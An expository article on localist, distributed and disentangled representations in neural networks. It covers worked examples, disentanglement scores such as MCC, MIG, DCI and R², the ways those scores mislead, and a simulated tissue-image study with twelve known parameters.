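# Distributed and localist representations: why learned units often fail to match known source factors one-to-one

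## What localist, distributed and disentangled mean

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, usually applies a simple function to the sum, and outputs a single number, its activation. A layer's activations together form that layer's representation of the current input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what each unit should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, a particular unit stands for.

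That is hard to check with photographs and ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the things that went into them. It is easier when an experimenter made the data. For example, a program that draws coloured shapes picks a colour and a shape before it draws, so both are on record for every picture. Known variables like these are called source factors. They are compared with learned units. A unit is any single coordinate of a learned representation, such as a neuron, a coordinate of the compressed code inside an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input), or an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds another network's activations from a few entries at a time. The more common word "feature" is too loose here. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists both single neurons and directions in activation space among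 the word's current meanings.

### Four objects in three codes

Suppose the pictures show only four objects, all equally common: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The source factors are colour, with red as 1 and blue as 0, and shape, with square as 1 and circle as 0. This is a smaller version of the coloured shapes example that Thorpe used in 1989 to compare neural codes, and that Olah (2023) applied to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. Here are three ways to code the objects.

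| Object | Object code (one unit per object) | Factor code (colour, shape) | Mixed code (colour + shape, colour − shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The object code is a local, or localist, representation because it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. These definitions come from the chapter *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the usual reference for the distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, cites the chapter in its history of the field.

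The factor code is localist for colour and shape, since one unit carries each. It is distributed for the four objects, because identifying the red square takes both units and the colour unit is on for two different objects. Hinton and colleagues explain that in a code like this, each unit stands for a set of items, and the item represented is whatever lies in the overlap of the active sets. For example, the red square is the only object in both the set of red things and the set of square things.

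So whether a code is localist or distributed depends on which things are being coded, and the same code can be both. Plaut and McClelland (2010) made this point in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, during a dispute with Bowers over whether the brain has cells for single objects. Their example was a well-known model of reading with a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The word "time" turns on four letter units, each of which is also turned on by other words. The letter layer is therefore localist for letters (in a given position) and distributed for words.

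The mixed code is distributed for both lists. When its sum unit reads 1, the object is either a red circle or a blue square, and these have neither colour nor shape in common. A reading of 2 or 0 does settle the object, so the unit is far from useless. But over the four objects it correlates at 0.71 with colour and at 0.71 with shape, and the difference unit does no better (0.71 and −0.71). An experimenter looking for the colour unit would find two equally poor candidates. Yet the code has lost nothing. With u₁ for the sum unit and u₂ for the difference unit,

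colour = (u₁ + u₂) / 2 and shape = (u₁ − u₂) / 2.

### Units as axes

If the activations of two units are treated as coordinates, each object is a point in a plane. A basis is the set of axes used to read the coordinates, and the axes given by the units are one basis. In the factor code, the four objects are the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. In the mixed code, they are the corners of a larger square standing on one corner. Apart from the change in size and a mirror flip, the mixed code is the factor code rotated by 45 degrees.

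A rotation preserves every distance between objects and changes only which directions line up with units. Colour still has its own direction in the mixed code, the diagonal along which both activations rise together. That diagonal is a simple case of a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat part of the space of activations. A subspace need not line up with any unit.

Researchers disagree about how important individual units' axes are for describing what a network represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypotheses. The first is that neurons form a "privileged" basis for encoding information. The second, the linear representation hypothesis, is that information is encoded in linear subspaces, of which a single neuron is only a special case. The paper also cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts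 non-linearly, in which case a linear direction can't capture those concepts.

The rotation makes no difference to a later layer that takes weighted sums. A later unit can compute a × colour + b × shape from the mixed code by using the weights (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Olah calls a rotated code distributed only in a trivial sense, because the geometry is unchanged, and sets the case aside. But the rotation matters to someone who inspects units one at a time, because every unit now looks like a blend.

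### Contrasts that are easy to run together

"Distributed" is often used as the opposite of several different things, partly because "localist" has a competing definition. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes a 1995 passage in which Thorpe says that activity in a local unit has a meaning by itself, while a unit in a distributed code can't be interpreted without knowing the state of the others. Roy makes this the only test. By that test, the letter units of the reading model are localist however many words they help to spell, and so is the colour unit of the factor code. Most of the disagreement with Plaut and McClelland disappears once one specifies which list of items the units are meant to represent, since one can tell the colour from the colour unit alone, but not the object.

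Units can be more or less readable. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, argues that calling the units of a distributed code uninterpretable is an overstatement, because some of them may be highly selective for one item or class. The sum unit slightly supports this point, since its value identifies the object half of the time.

Sparse and dense describe how many units are active, whatever the units mean. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a binary code as the average fraction of units that are active for an item. This fraction is a quarter for the object code and a half for the factor code. Local codes have the lowest fractions, and dense codes have fractions of about one half. A sparse code, which activates a small and different set of units for each item, falls between them and can be thoroughly distributed. Some papers use the terms differently.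 *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts "sparse" with "distributed" coding and treats sparse coding as localized.

A table by Földiák, which Martin reproduces, shows ten stimuli and ten binary units, and it separates how many units a stimulus activates from how many stimuli a unit responds to. One stimulus activates a single unit, which is as sparse as a pattern can be, but that unit also responds to three other stimuli. Another unit responds to only one stimulus, but that stimulus also activates a second unit. On average, a stimulus activates 0.24 of the units and a unit responds to 0.24 of the stimuli. These averages match because both count the same entries in the table, and they reveal little about any particular unit.

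Sparseness also depends on the basis. If the four-object example had used +1 and −1 for the factor values, both units of the factor code would be active for every object, while exactly one unit of the mixed code would be active for each. The mixed code would then be sparser, even though neither of its units stands for a factor. Foldiak and Endres note more generally that an invertible linear transformation can greatly change a code's sparseness without changing what a linear readout can get from it.

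Units also differ in how closely related the things that activate them are. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word for neurons into which a network has packed many unrelated concepts. The sum unit is a mild case, but a letter unit is not polysemantic, because the words that activate it all contain the letter. Plaut and McClelland distinguish relatedness from sparsity, using the example of cells in the rodent hippocampus that fire when the animal is in certain places. The population is sparsely active, yet one cell can fire in quite different places in two very similar environments.

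In a disentangled representation, each unit, or each separate group of units, varies with only one source factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a somewhat broader formal definition, in which a rule assigns every source factor to one component of the learned representation, and each component may depend only on the factors assigned to it. The object code is localist for objects but not disentangled, because changing either the colour or the shape switches off the red-square unit. A disentangled code also doesn't need one unit per value. If there were four colours, two binary units could represent colour and another could represent shape, which would keep colour and shape separate even though no single unit stood for red.

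Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, warn against confusing disentangling with discarding information. A network that ignored shape could have a unit that responds only to colour, but it would be useless for a later task that depended on shape. They recommend disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports no universal consensus on what "disentangled" and the related term "factorized" mean. Whether units count as disentangled also depends on which factors are listed. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes learned units in a model of visual motion that carried equal information about the x, y and z components of an observer's velocity. The units were badly entangled with respect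 to those components, but when velocity was described by speed and direction instead, they encoded only speed.

Finally, information can be present in a layer without being readable from one unit. All three codes contain the object's colour, but only the factor code has a single unit whose activation gives it. Researchers usually look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. A probe for red would succeed on the object code by adding the red-square unit to the red-circle unit. Olah uses a similar case as a caution, since it seems wrong to conclude from the probe's success that the code has a feature for red. Conversely, a score that compares single units with single factors can be low for the mixed code even when a probe is perfect.

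### Why networks spread their codes

A code with one unit per object is easy to read but soon needs a very large number of units. Bengio and colleagues point out that N units can distinguish only N cases in a one-hot code, where exactly one unit is on at a time, but up to 2^N cases if the units are binary and can switch on and off independently. Thirty units distinguish 30 cases in the one-hot code and more than a billion in the other. If only k units can be active at once, the exponent is k instead of N, which is still a large gain. The gain comes from reusing units across objects. A unit for red can learn from both red squares and red circles, whereas the red-square unit in the object code learns only from red squares.

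Hinton and colleagues had found something similar for continuous quantities. Suppose n units record the position of a point in k-dimensional space, and each unit is on when the point is within its own zone of radius r. The zones are scattered at random and overlap. As the point moves along a line, the code changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone. The researchers measured accuracy by the number of different codes along the line, which is proportional to n × r^(k−1). Larger zones therefore give a more accurate code, contrary to most people's intuition. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. If the zones are small and do not overlap, accuracy grows only with the k-th root of n.

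Spreading a representation across units has drawbacks. Coarse zones fail when several points lie close together, and neighbouring points share most of their active units, so they tend to have similar effects on later layers. The object code can show a red square and a blue circle together by turning on two units. A code with separate units for red, blue, square and circle would turn on the same four units for both that pair and a red circle with a blue square, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem. With the object code, a later unit can also use a weighted sum and a threshold to respond only to red squares and blue circles. Neither the factor code nor the mixed code allows this in one step.

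These are good reasons to use the mixed code or the factor code instead of the object code, but they don't favour the mixed code over the factor code. Both use two units, distinguish the four objects, and allow a weighted sum to recover colour. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that a one-to-one match is impossible when independent concepts outnumber neurons and so cannot all have perpendicular directions. Representing them all anyway is called superposition. The example has a unit available for each factor, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain why a network that has learned both factors might not represent each in its own unit.

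## How a match between units and factors is measured

The mixed code of the last section, whose two units carry the sum and the difference of colour and shape, is small enough that one can work out every common score by hand. The arithmetic is simpler if the factors take the values +1 and −1. Let colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, with all four objects still equally common. The units are

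u₁ = (c + s)/√2 and u₂ = (c − s)/√2.

Dividing by √2 gives each unit a variance of 1 and leaves the correlations as they were:

| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sum unit u₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Difference unit u₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Many scores start from a table like this, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, divide the calculation into two steps. The first estimates how strongly each unit relates to each factor, using correlation or another measure. The second reduces the table to one number, and the choice of reduction largely determines what the score measures.

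The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the mutual information gap (MIG) and the first two parts of DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measure whether single units match single factors. Linear R² and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measure whether the units together are enough to recover the factors.

### Matching single units to single factors

MCC gives each factor its own unit, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations over the K factors:

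MCC = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σₖ |corr(zₖ, u_π(k))|,

where zₖ is factor k and u_π(k) is the unit paired with it. In the sum-and-difference code, both possible pairings give (0.71 + 0.71)/2 = 0.71. That may look like a fair match, but it is the lowest value that any rotation of two independent factors can produce. With more factors, MCC can go lower. Twelve units can share twelve independent factors so evenly that every correlation has a size of 1/√12, or 0.29, and still lose nothing.

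Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, use a looser version of MCC that takes the best unit for each factor, even if two factors share a unit. If noise replaced the difference unit, this version would stay at 0.71, while the one-to-one version would fall to about 0.35.

MIG, which *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced, uses mutual information: the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor it takes the gap between the two most informative units and divides by the factor's entropy H, which is its total uncertainty:

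MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best unit; zₖ) − I(second-best unit; zₖ)] / H(zₖ).

Colour has an entropy of one bit. Half of the time, the sum unit u₁ is √2 or −√2, which determines the colour. The rest of the time it is 0, which leaves red and blue equally likely. The sum unit therefore carries half a bit of information about colour. The difference unit carries the same amount, and each unit also carries half a bit about shape, so MIG is 0. For continuous units, Locatello and colleagues estimate the information by sorting activations from 10,000 samples into 20 bins.

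Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. In the version that Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out, one trains a probe to predict each factor from all m units and records Rᵢⱼ, the share of unit i in predicting factor j. The shares for each factor add up to 1. Rescaling each unit's row so that it also adds up to 1 gives Pᵢⱼ, which describes how the unit's importance divides among the factors. Then

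Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ and Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_m Rᵢⱼ.

Disentanglement D is the average of Dᵢ over units, weighted by each unit's importance. It equals 1 when each unit helps predict only one factor. Completeness C is the average of Cⱼ over factors and equals 1 when the probe predicts each factor from a single unit. Informativeness I is one minus the probe's prediction error.

A linear probe recovers colour as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and shape as (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The weights all have the same size, so every share is one half. D and C are therefore both 0, and I is 1.

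Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) often differ. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) uses the example of rectangles with length x and width y. A code with units x, x², y and y³ has one factor per unit but two units per factor, so it scores well on disentanglement and worse on completeness. A code with only one unit can't spread a factor over several units, even if that unit mixes length and width.

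MIG belongs with the completeness measures, because it doesn't fall when one unit encodes several factors. Locatello and colleagues show two autoencoders, trained on images of 3D shapes, that look about equally disentangled. Their MIG scores are 0.66 and 0.33, but their D scores rank them in the opposite order, at 0.77 and 0.94.

D can also be too low when each unit mostly matches one factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider eleven units, each with 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of ten others. D is only 0.6, because the entropy formula gives a lot of weight to a small remainder if it is evenly spread.

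### Recovering the factors from all units together

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the units explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the factor).

When the units are uncorrelated with one another, as they are here, the R² for a factor is the sum of its squared correlations with the units. For colour that is 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, and the same holds for shape, so the table that gave an MCC of 0.71 gives a perfect R².

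CCA finds the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of factors that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. If the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the units are too, the canonical correlations are the singular values of the correlation table. These are the amounts by which the table, used as a linear map, stretches space along its main directions. The table here is a rotation with a mirror flip, which leaves lengths unchanged, so both canonical correlations are 1.

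R² and canonical correlation can disagree when information is missing. If a network kept only the unit that sums colour and shape, R² would be 0.5 for each factor. The single canonical correlation would still be 1, because the unit matches that sum exactly. A high top canonical correlation therefore doesn't mean that any particular factor is recoverable.

| Score | What it measures | One unit per factor | Sum and difference |
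|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Best one-to-one correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| MIG | Lead of the best unit over the second-best | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | One factor per unit | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | One unit per factor | 1 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | Prediction from all units | 1 | 1 |
| Linear R² | Linear recovery of each factor | 1 | 1 |
| Canonical correlations | Linear recovery of combinations | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

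A network can learn the factors and still get a low one-to-one score. Eastwood and colleagues took the labels for the seven known factors in a real dataset, about a million photographs of a robotic arm, and mixed them linearly and almost evenly. The mixed labels scored 0.13 for disentanglement (D) and 0.22 for completeness (C), but 1.0 for informativeness (I).

A low MCC or MIG doesn't identify the type of code either. In the object code from the last section, each unit correlates at 0.58 with both colour and shape, so MCC is 0.58, MIG is 0 and R² is 1. These scores are similar to the mixed code's, even though each unit in the object code stands for exactly one object.

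There is also a theoretical reason to accept a linear readout. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* reports that, for a broad class of models, two models that give the data equal likelihood have the same representation up to a linear transformation, provided the data are diverse enough. The likelihood then gives no reason to prefer the factor code to the mixed code. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues accordingly suggest in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a similarity measure should ignore changes that leave a model's distribution the same. R² and CCA ignore every invertible linear change to the units, including rescaling, so a factor stored at a thousandth of the strength of the others can still score 1 if there is no noise.

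Some researchers choose a score that matches the type of claim they are testing. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) reports MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual factors, and R² where it guarantees recovery of only a subspace.

### Where the scores mislead

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, February 2026) examines the scores used in research on identifiability. A factor is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Researchers in this area usually prove that a method recovers the factors and then check the result with a score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

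Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy has two axes. The first is whether the factors are independent, correlated, or tied together by an exact law. The second is the encoder, the function that turns the factors into units. An encoder may give each factor its own unit (possibly through a nonlinear function), mix the factors linearly, or leave some out. If it has more units than there are factors, the extra units can be copies, mixtures, or parts of a joint code for one factor. The researchers built these encoders by hand instead of training them, so any misleading result comes from the score and not from a failure of training. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

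The paper's taxonomy grades linear mixing by the condition number, which doesn't capture the mixing in the sum-and-difference code. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest stretch to its smallest, and the paper treats a value of 1 as equivalent to one unit per factor. But every rotation has a condition number of 1, including the one that produced this code, because a rotation stretches all directions equally even when it mixes the factors thoroughly.

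Correlated factors can inflate MCC. Suppose one unit carries z₁ + 0.5z₂ and another carries 0.5z₁ + z₂. If the factors are independent, each unit correlates at 0.89 with its main factor. If the factors correlate at 0.9, the formula in the paper gives 0.99 for the same encoder. In the experiments, mixed encoders reached an MCC of up to 0.97 when the factors were correlated. D fell close to zero for even moderate mixing, so it barely distinguishes a code that keeps all the information from one that keeps none.

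The paper states that correlated factors inflate MCC under linear mixing in general, but the sum-and-difference code is an exception. If colour and shape were correlated at 0.9, the sum unit would correlate at 0.97 with either factor and the difference unit at only 0.22, so MCC would fall to 0.60, from 0.71 with uncorrelated factors. Correlated factors make MCC hard to interpret because they can either raise or lower it.

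A different problem is that some scores can stay high when factors are missing. When the researchers dropped factors from a set of ten, MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because their version averages only over the pairs it can form. They also prove that, with enough data, D and C approach 1 however many factors are missing, since a factor that no unit predicts gets almost no weight. Their experiments are less clear. One summary reports a perfect D with nine of the ten factors gone, while another describes a steady decline. Informativeness does fall, and so does R², roughly in line with the share of factors kept.

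A code can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it does include determine the missing one. The paper's example is an electrical circuit with four measured quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so a code for temperature and current contains the information in all four. R² and D accounted for this kind of redundancy when one factor depended on a single other factor, but no score did when a factor depended on two others jointly.

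With more units than factors, the scores move in opposite directions. In one encoder, several units jointly carried each factor, for example as its sine and cosine. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. D correctly stayed near 1 because each unit still depended on only one factor. In another encoder, every unit was a linear mixture of all the factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was no less mixed. R² collapsed for an encoder with extra nonlinear units. All the main scores held steady only when the extra units were rescaled copies of single factors.

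This matters for sparse autoencoders, which usually have far more latents than an experimenter has labelled concepts. Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds on activations from two language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. D and I were high and C was low, and a probe generally needed about ten latents before its performance levelled off. The models' own neurons scored worse, but some of the difference in D could come simply from there being fewer neurons than latents. The low C is easier to trust because it agrees with the separate count of latents. Mueller and colleagues also found that changing the top latent for one concept often affected others, so a good correlational score doesn't establish that a unit controls only one concept.

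### Controls for a fair reading

A representation can score high even if it contains no information about the factors. Joshi and colleagues replaced the units with random numbers and obtained an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples. This can happen because MCC uses the best-matching unit, and the largest of many chance correlations can be high. For m random units and n samples, they estimate an expected score of at least roughly √(2 ln m / n).

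They advise against relying on MCC when the ratio of units to samples (m/n) is above 0.1, but their own formula does not depend on that ratio alone. Five units with 10 samples and 4,096 units with 8,192 samples both have a ratio of 0.5, yet the formula gives about 0.57 for the first and 0.05 for the second. It is safer to follow their other recommendation and compute every score on a random encoder with the same numbers of units, samples and factors as a reported baseline. Shuffling the factor labels across samples gives a similar baseline while keeping the real activations.

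R² and CCA need held-out data because overfitting inflates both. A regression on m units of pure noise explains about m/(n − 1) of a factor's variance in the n samples used to fit it. With 64 units and 500 samples that is 0.13, and the fit is perfect once there are as many units as samples. On held-out samples, R² for noise should be about zero, as Joshi and colleagues found in their experiments. Small samples are also a problem for the one-to-one scores. Locatello and colleagues got fairly stable results from 10,000 examples and much less stable ones from 100.

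The choice of probe can matter as much as the choice of score. On the robotic arm photographs, Eastwood and colleagues measured a D of 0.22 for raw pixels when the probe was a small neural network. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, D was 0.84, although few people would call pixels a disentangled representation. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formulas, ideally computed from two tables, one based on boosted decision trees and one on mutual information.

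Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, D and R² all reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many units as factors. For the sum-and-difference code, these scores are 0.71, 0 and 1 respectively, and they are reliable only in the sense that each correctly measures a different property. When there are more units than factors, Joshi and colleagues trust no single score and advise using several, together with a control that has equal numbers of units and factors.

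For correlated factors, some researchers prefer R², which avoids the inflation of MCC. But R² cannot test whether single units match factors, since it is the same whether each unit encodes one factor or the units mix them. R² can also be high for a factor the network has not learned. If colour and shape correlate at 0.9, a network that has learned only colour gets an R² of 0.81 for shape. If the experimenter controls the program that generates the data, it is simpler to draw a test set with independent factors, even if those in the training data were correlated.

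## Simulated tissue images with twelve known parameters

Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, generated 10,000 artificial tissue images, each 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, from independently drawn parameters. The motive was a statistical problem in analysing tumour slides. A network produces hundreds of numbers per slide, and researchers need to know which would reappear with new slides and a newly trained network.

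### How the program makes an image

Each image shows discs in three colours, and each colour stands for a type of cell. Twelve parameters control the image, and ten of them also determine an outcome y, which stands for the patient's prognosis.

| Factor | What it controls | Range | Weight in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of cells | 50 to 1000 | 0.5 |
| ν_Λ | Roughness of the overall cell density | 0 to 8 | −0.5 |
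| α_Λ | Bandwidth of the overall cell density | 0 to 8 | −0.5 |
| β₁ | Frequency of type 1 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 1 |
| β₂, β₃ | Frequency of types 2 and 3 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −1 each |
| ν_B | Roughness of the cell-type densities | 0 to 3 | −0.5 |
| α_B | Bandwidth of the cell-type densities | 0 to 3 | −0.5 |
| τ | Separation of the cell types | 0 to 3 | 0.5 |
| λ₁ | Cell size, type 1 | 100 to 500 | 1 |
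| λ₂, λ₃ | Cell size, types 2 and 3 | 100 to 500 | 0 |

The program starts with a random surface Λ(x), which sets how densely cells occur at each position x. The logarithm of Λ is a Gaussian random field, so its values are random but similar at nearby points. The bandwidth α sets how far this similarity extends, and the "roughness" ν sets how smooth the surface is in detail (despite the name, larger values make it smoother). The program then scatters N cells, more densely where Λ is high.

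Three more surfaces, one for each type, decide what the cells are:

B_r(x) = exp(β_r + field_r(x)),

P(a cell at x is type r) = B_r(x)^τ / [B₁(x)^τ + B₂(x)^τ + B₃(x)^τ].

If τ is 0, the types are equally likely everywhere. A large τ gives each type its own region. Finally, each cell gets a random radius with a mean of 5/λ_r, so a larger λ_r means smaller cells.

To compute y, the program standardises each factor, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results, with no noise. Because the factors are independent, each one contributes the square of its weight to the variance of y. The four factors with weights of 1 or −1 each account for 18% of the variance, and the six with half weights each account for 4.5%. The factors determine y exactly, but the learners receive only the image, which is a random draw and may reveal some of the factors poorly.

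### What the heatmaps show

Sankaran compared three learners:

- A convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters across the image, trained to predict y. Its last layer has 512 units.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild the images and never sees y. Its code has 64 units.
- Random convolutional features (RCF). Each of the 1,048 units is a filter made from a small patch of a randomly chosen training image, and its activation is the filter's average response over the whole image. There is no gradient training.

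The learners were trained on 15%, 50% or 90% of the images, and the rest were kept for later analysis. For each learner and split, Sankaran trained 20 versions on bootstrap samples (random samples of the training images drawn with replacement), for a total of 180 models.

The main evidence on units is a set of heatmaps of the correlation between every unit and every factor over 2,000 images, for two runs of each learner. The units formed clusters, and those in the same cluster shared a pattern of correlations with several factors. In one CNN run, for example, a cluster correlated strongly and negatively with λ₁, τ and y, and positively with N. All three learners also had large subsets of units that correlated only weakly with every factor. None of the learners had a simple correspondence between units and factors, such as one group of units representing the number of cells and another representing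 roughness.

Many units correlated with the number of cells and with λ₁, but bandwidth, roughness and cell-type frequency had weak correlations or none, depending on the learner. The units that did respond to bandwidth or roughness did not distinguish between the two. The clusters were clearest in the CNN and the VAE, while correlations in the random filters changed more gradually from unit to unit.

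*Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (Sankaran, 2023), a peer-reviewed successor, describes the same patterns in heatmaps of smaller models, with 64 units for the CNN and the VAE. Both papers used the same simulator and models that are small by current standards. Both also describe the heatmaps in words, without counting clusters or setting a threshold for "weak". The heatmaps are good evidence that no factor had a unit to itself in these models, but they don't show how often that would happen elsewhere.

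The failure to separate bandwidth from roughness may be due more to the images than to the learners. Larger values of either make a surface smoother. The bandwidths also run up to 3 and 8, while the image is only about one unit wide on the same scale, so many of the surfaces are nearly flat across it. A few hundred scattered cells give little information about the fine shape of a nearly flat surface. Neither paper estimates how well any method could recover the factors from the images, so one can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the networks.

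### Reading a cluster of units

The simplest explanation of a cluster is that its units respond to nearly the same direction. If 200 of 512 units respond to the same combination of cell number and cell size, the heatmap has 200 similar columns that represent one underlying quantity. Sankaran concludes that the learners produce many highly correlated units and that the effective number of dimensions is often small. *Analyzing feature activations across datasets* (2021), a set of teaching notes that uses a cat-versus-dog classifier, makes the same observation about real-world models. It groups images by their activations instead of inspecting one unit at a time.

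The shared quantity may be something that is natural to measure in an image but isn't on the list of factors. The CNN cluster that rises with N and falls with λ₁ may be an example. If cells did not overlap, the area covered by type 1 would be roughly proportional to N/λ₁², since more cells and larger cells both add area. Over the ranges in the table, N/λ₁² correlates at 0.41 with N, −0.67 with λ₁ and −0.20 with y. The signs match those of the cluster, but covered area doesn't account for the cluster's negative correlation with τ. A unit that measured covered area would look like a blend of two factors even though it measured a single, simple property of the image.

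Two units can have similar columns without being copies of each other. If the listed factors linearly explain a share R² of each unit's variance, two units with identical columns can have any correlation from 2R² − 1 to 1. If R² is 0.9, they correlate at 0.8 or more and are close to being copies. If R² is 0.25, the correlation could be as low as −0.5, because the parts of their activations that the factors don't explain may vary in exactly opposite ways. Checking whether units are copies requires correlating them with each other, or counting how many principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) account for nearly all of the variance.

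The heatmaps also make clusters look sharper than they are. A clustering algorithm places similar columns side by side, which can produce visible blocks even when the units vary continuously. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe a way to check whether clusters are real. The researcher plots each unit as a point whose coordinates are its regression coefficients on the factors, with one axis per factor. The researcher then compares the cloud of points with a single round cloud and looks for clusters only if the two differ significantly. Clusters on the axes would mean that separate groups of units respond to separate factors, while clusters off the axes would mean that each group responds to its own mixture of factors.

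Ostojic and Fusi use the term "mixed selectivity", which neuroscientists apply to neurons that respond to mixtures of variables. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares mixed selectivity with polysemantic units in artificial networks. The heatmaps of the CNN and the VAE suggest off-axis clusters, while those of the random filters look more like one continuous cloud. This difference is a visual impression, because Sankaran did not run the comparison with a round cloud.

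### Reading a weakly correlated unit

A unit that correlates weakly with every parameter may still be useful, because at least four quite different kinds of unit would show this pattern.

A unit can be an even mixture of factors. If it is the sum of k independent factors with equal weights, its correlation with each is 1/√k, which is 0.25 for 16 factors. The factors still determine the unit completely, so a linear regression of the unit on all of them has an R² of 1.

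Another is an interaction, such as a unit that computes c × s, where c and s are the colour and shape of the earlier examples, independent and each either +1 or −1. The unit's correlation with colour is the average of c × (c × s), which is the average of s, or 0. Its correlation with shape is also 0. Yet the unit is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two objects. A weighted sum and a threshold could not make this distinction from the factor code or the mixed code. Neuroscientists call this kind of response nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in which such neurons gave the population code more dimensions than neurons with pure or linearly mixed selectivity would, so a linear readout could make more distinctions.

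The unit may also respond to something that varies in the data but isn't on the list. The cat and dog network in *Analyzing feature activations across datasets* had a unit that responded to grass, and that unit would look vague to anyone who had only the animal labels. In the tissue simulation, the ten-column factor table stored with the images leaves out λ₂ and λ₃, the cell sizes of the second and third types, which affect the pixels just as λ₁ does. A VAE's training objective doesn't favour one colour of cell over another, so some of its units probably track λ₂ or λ₃ and would look weakly correlated with everything on the list.

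The last possibility is noise. A trained network usually gives the same activations for the same image, so a noisy unit here is one that responds to incidental details, such as the exact positions of the cells, or one that hardly varies. Some of the random filters had no variance over the images, and the plotting step added small random numbers to the filters' activations so that every correlation could be computed. Chance correlations matter less, because with 2,000 images a typical correlation between unrelated variables is about 0.02, and the largest among 512 units and twelve factors would be around 0.09.

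| What the unit carries | Correlation with each factor | R² on all factors | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of 16 factors | 0.25 | 1 | Linear regression of the unit on all factors |
| Product of two factors | 0 | 0 | Regression with products of factors added |
| Unlisted factor | 0 | 0 | Vary the suspected factor and hold the listed ones fixed |
| Noise | About 0 | About 0 | Redraw the image with all factors fixed, and look for the unit's direction in other runs |

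A simulator makes the last two tests easy, because it can produce a thousand images with the same twelve values. If a unit varies as much across those images as across the full set, it doesn't encode any function of the twelve factors.

Sankaran ran none of these four tests on individual units, but low correlations alone can show that a unit is not mostly a linear mixture of the twelve factors, whatever their weights. An even mix of all twelve would correlate at 0.29 with each. If every correlation is below 0.2, the squared correlations add up to at most 12 × 0.04, so the factors linearly explain at most 48% of the unit's variance. If every correlation is below 0.1, the limit is 12%.

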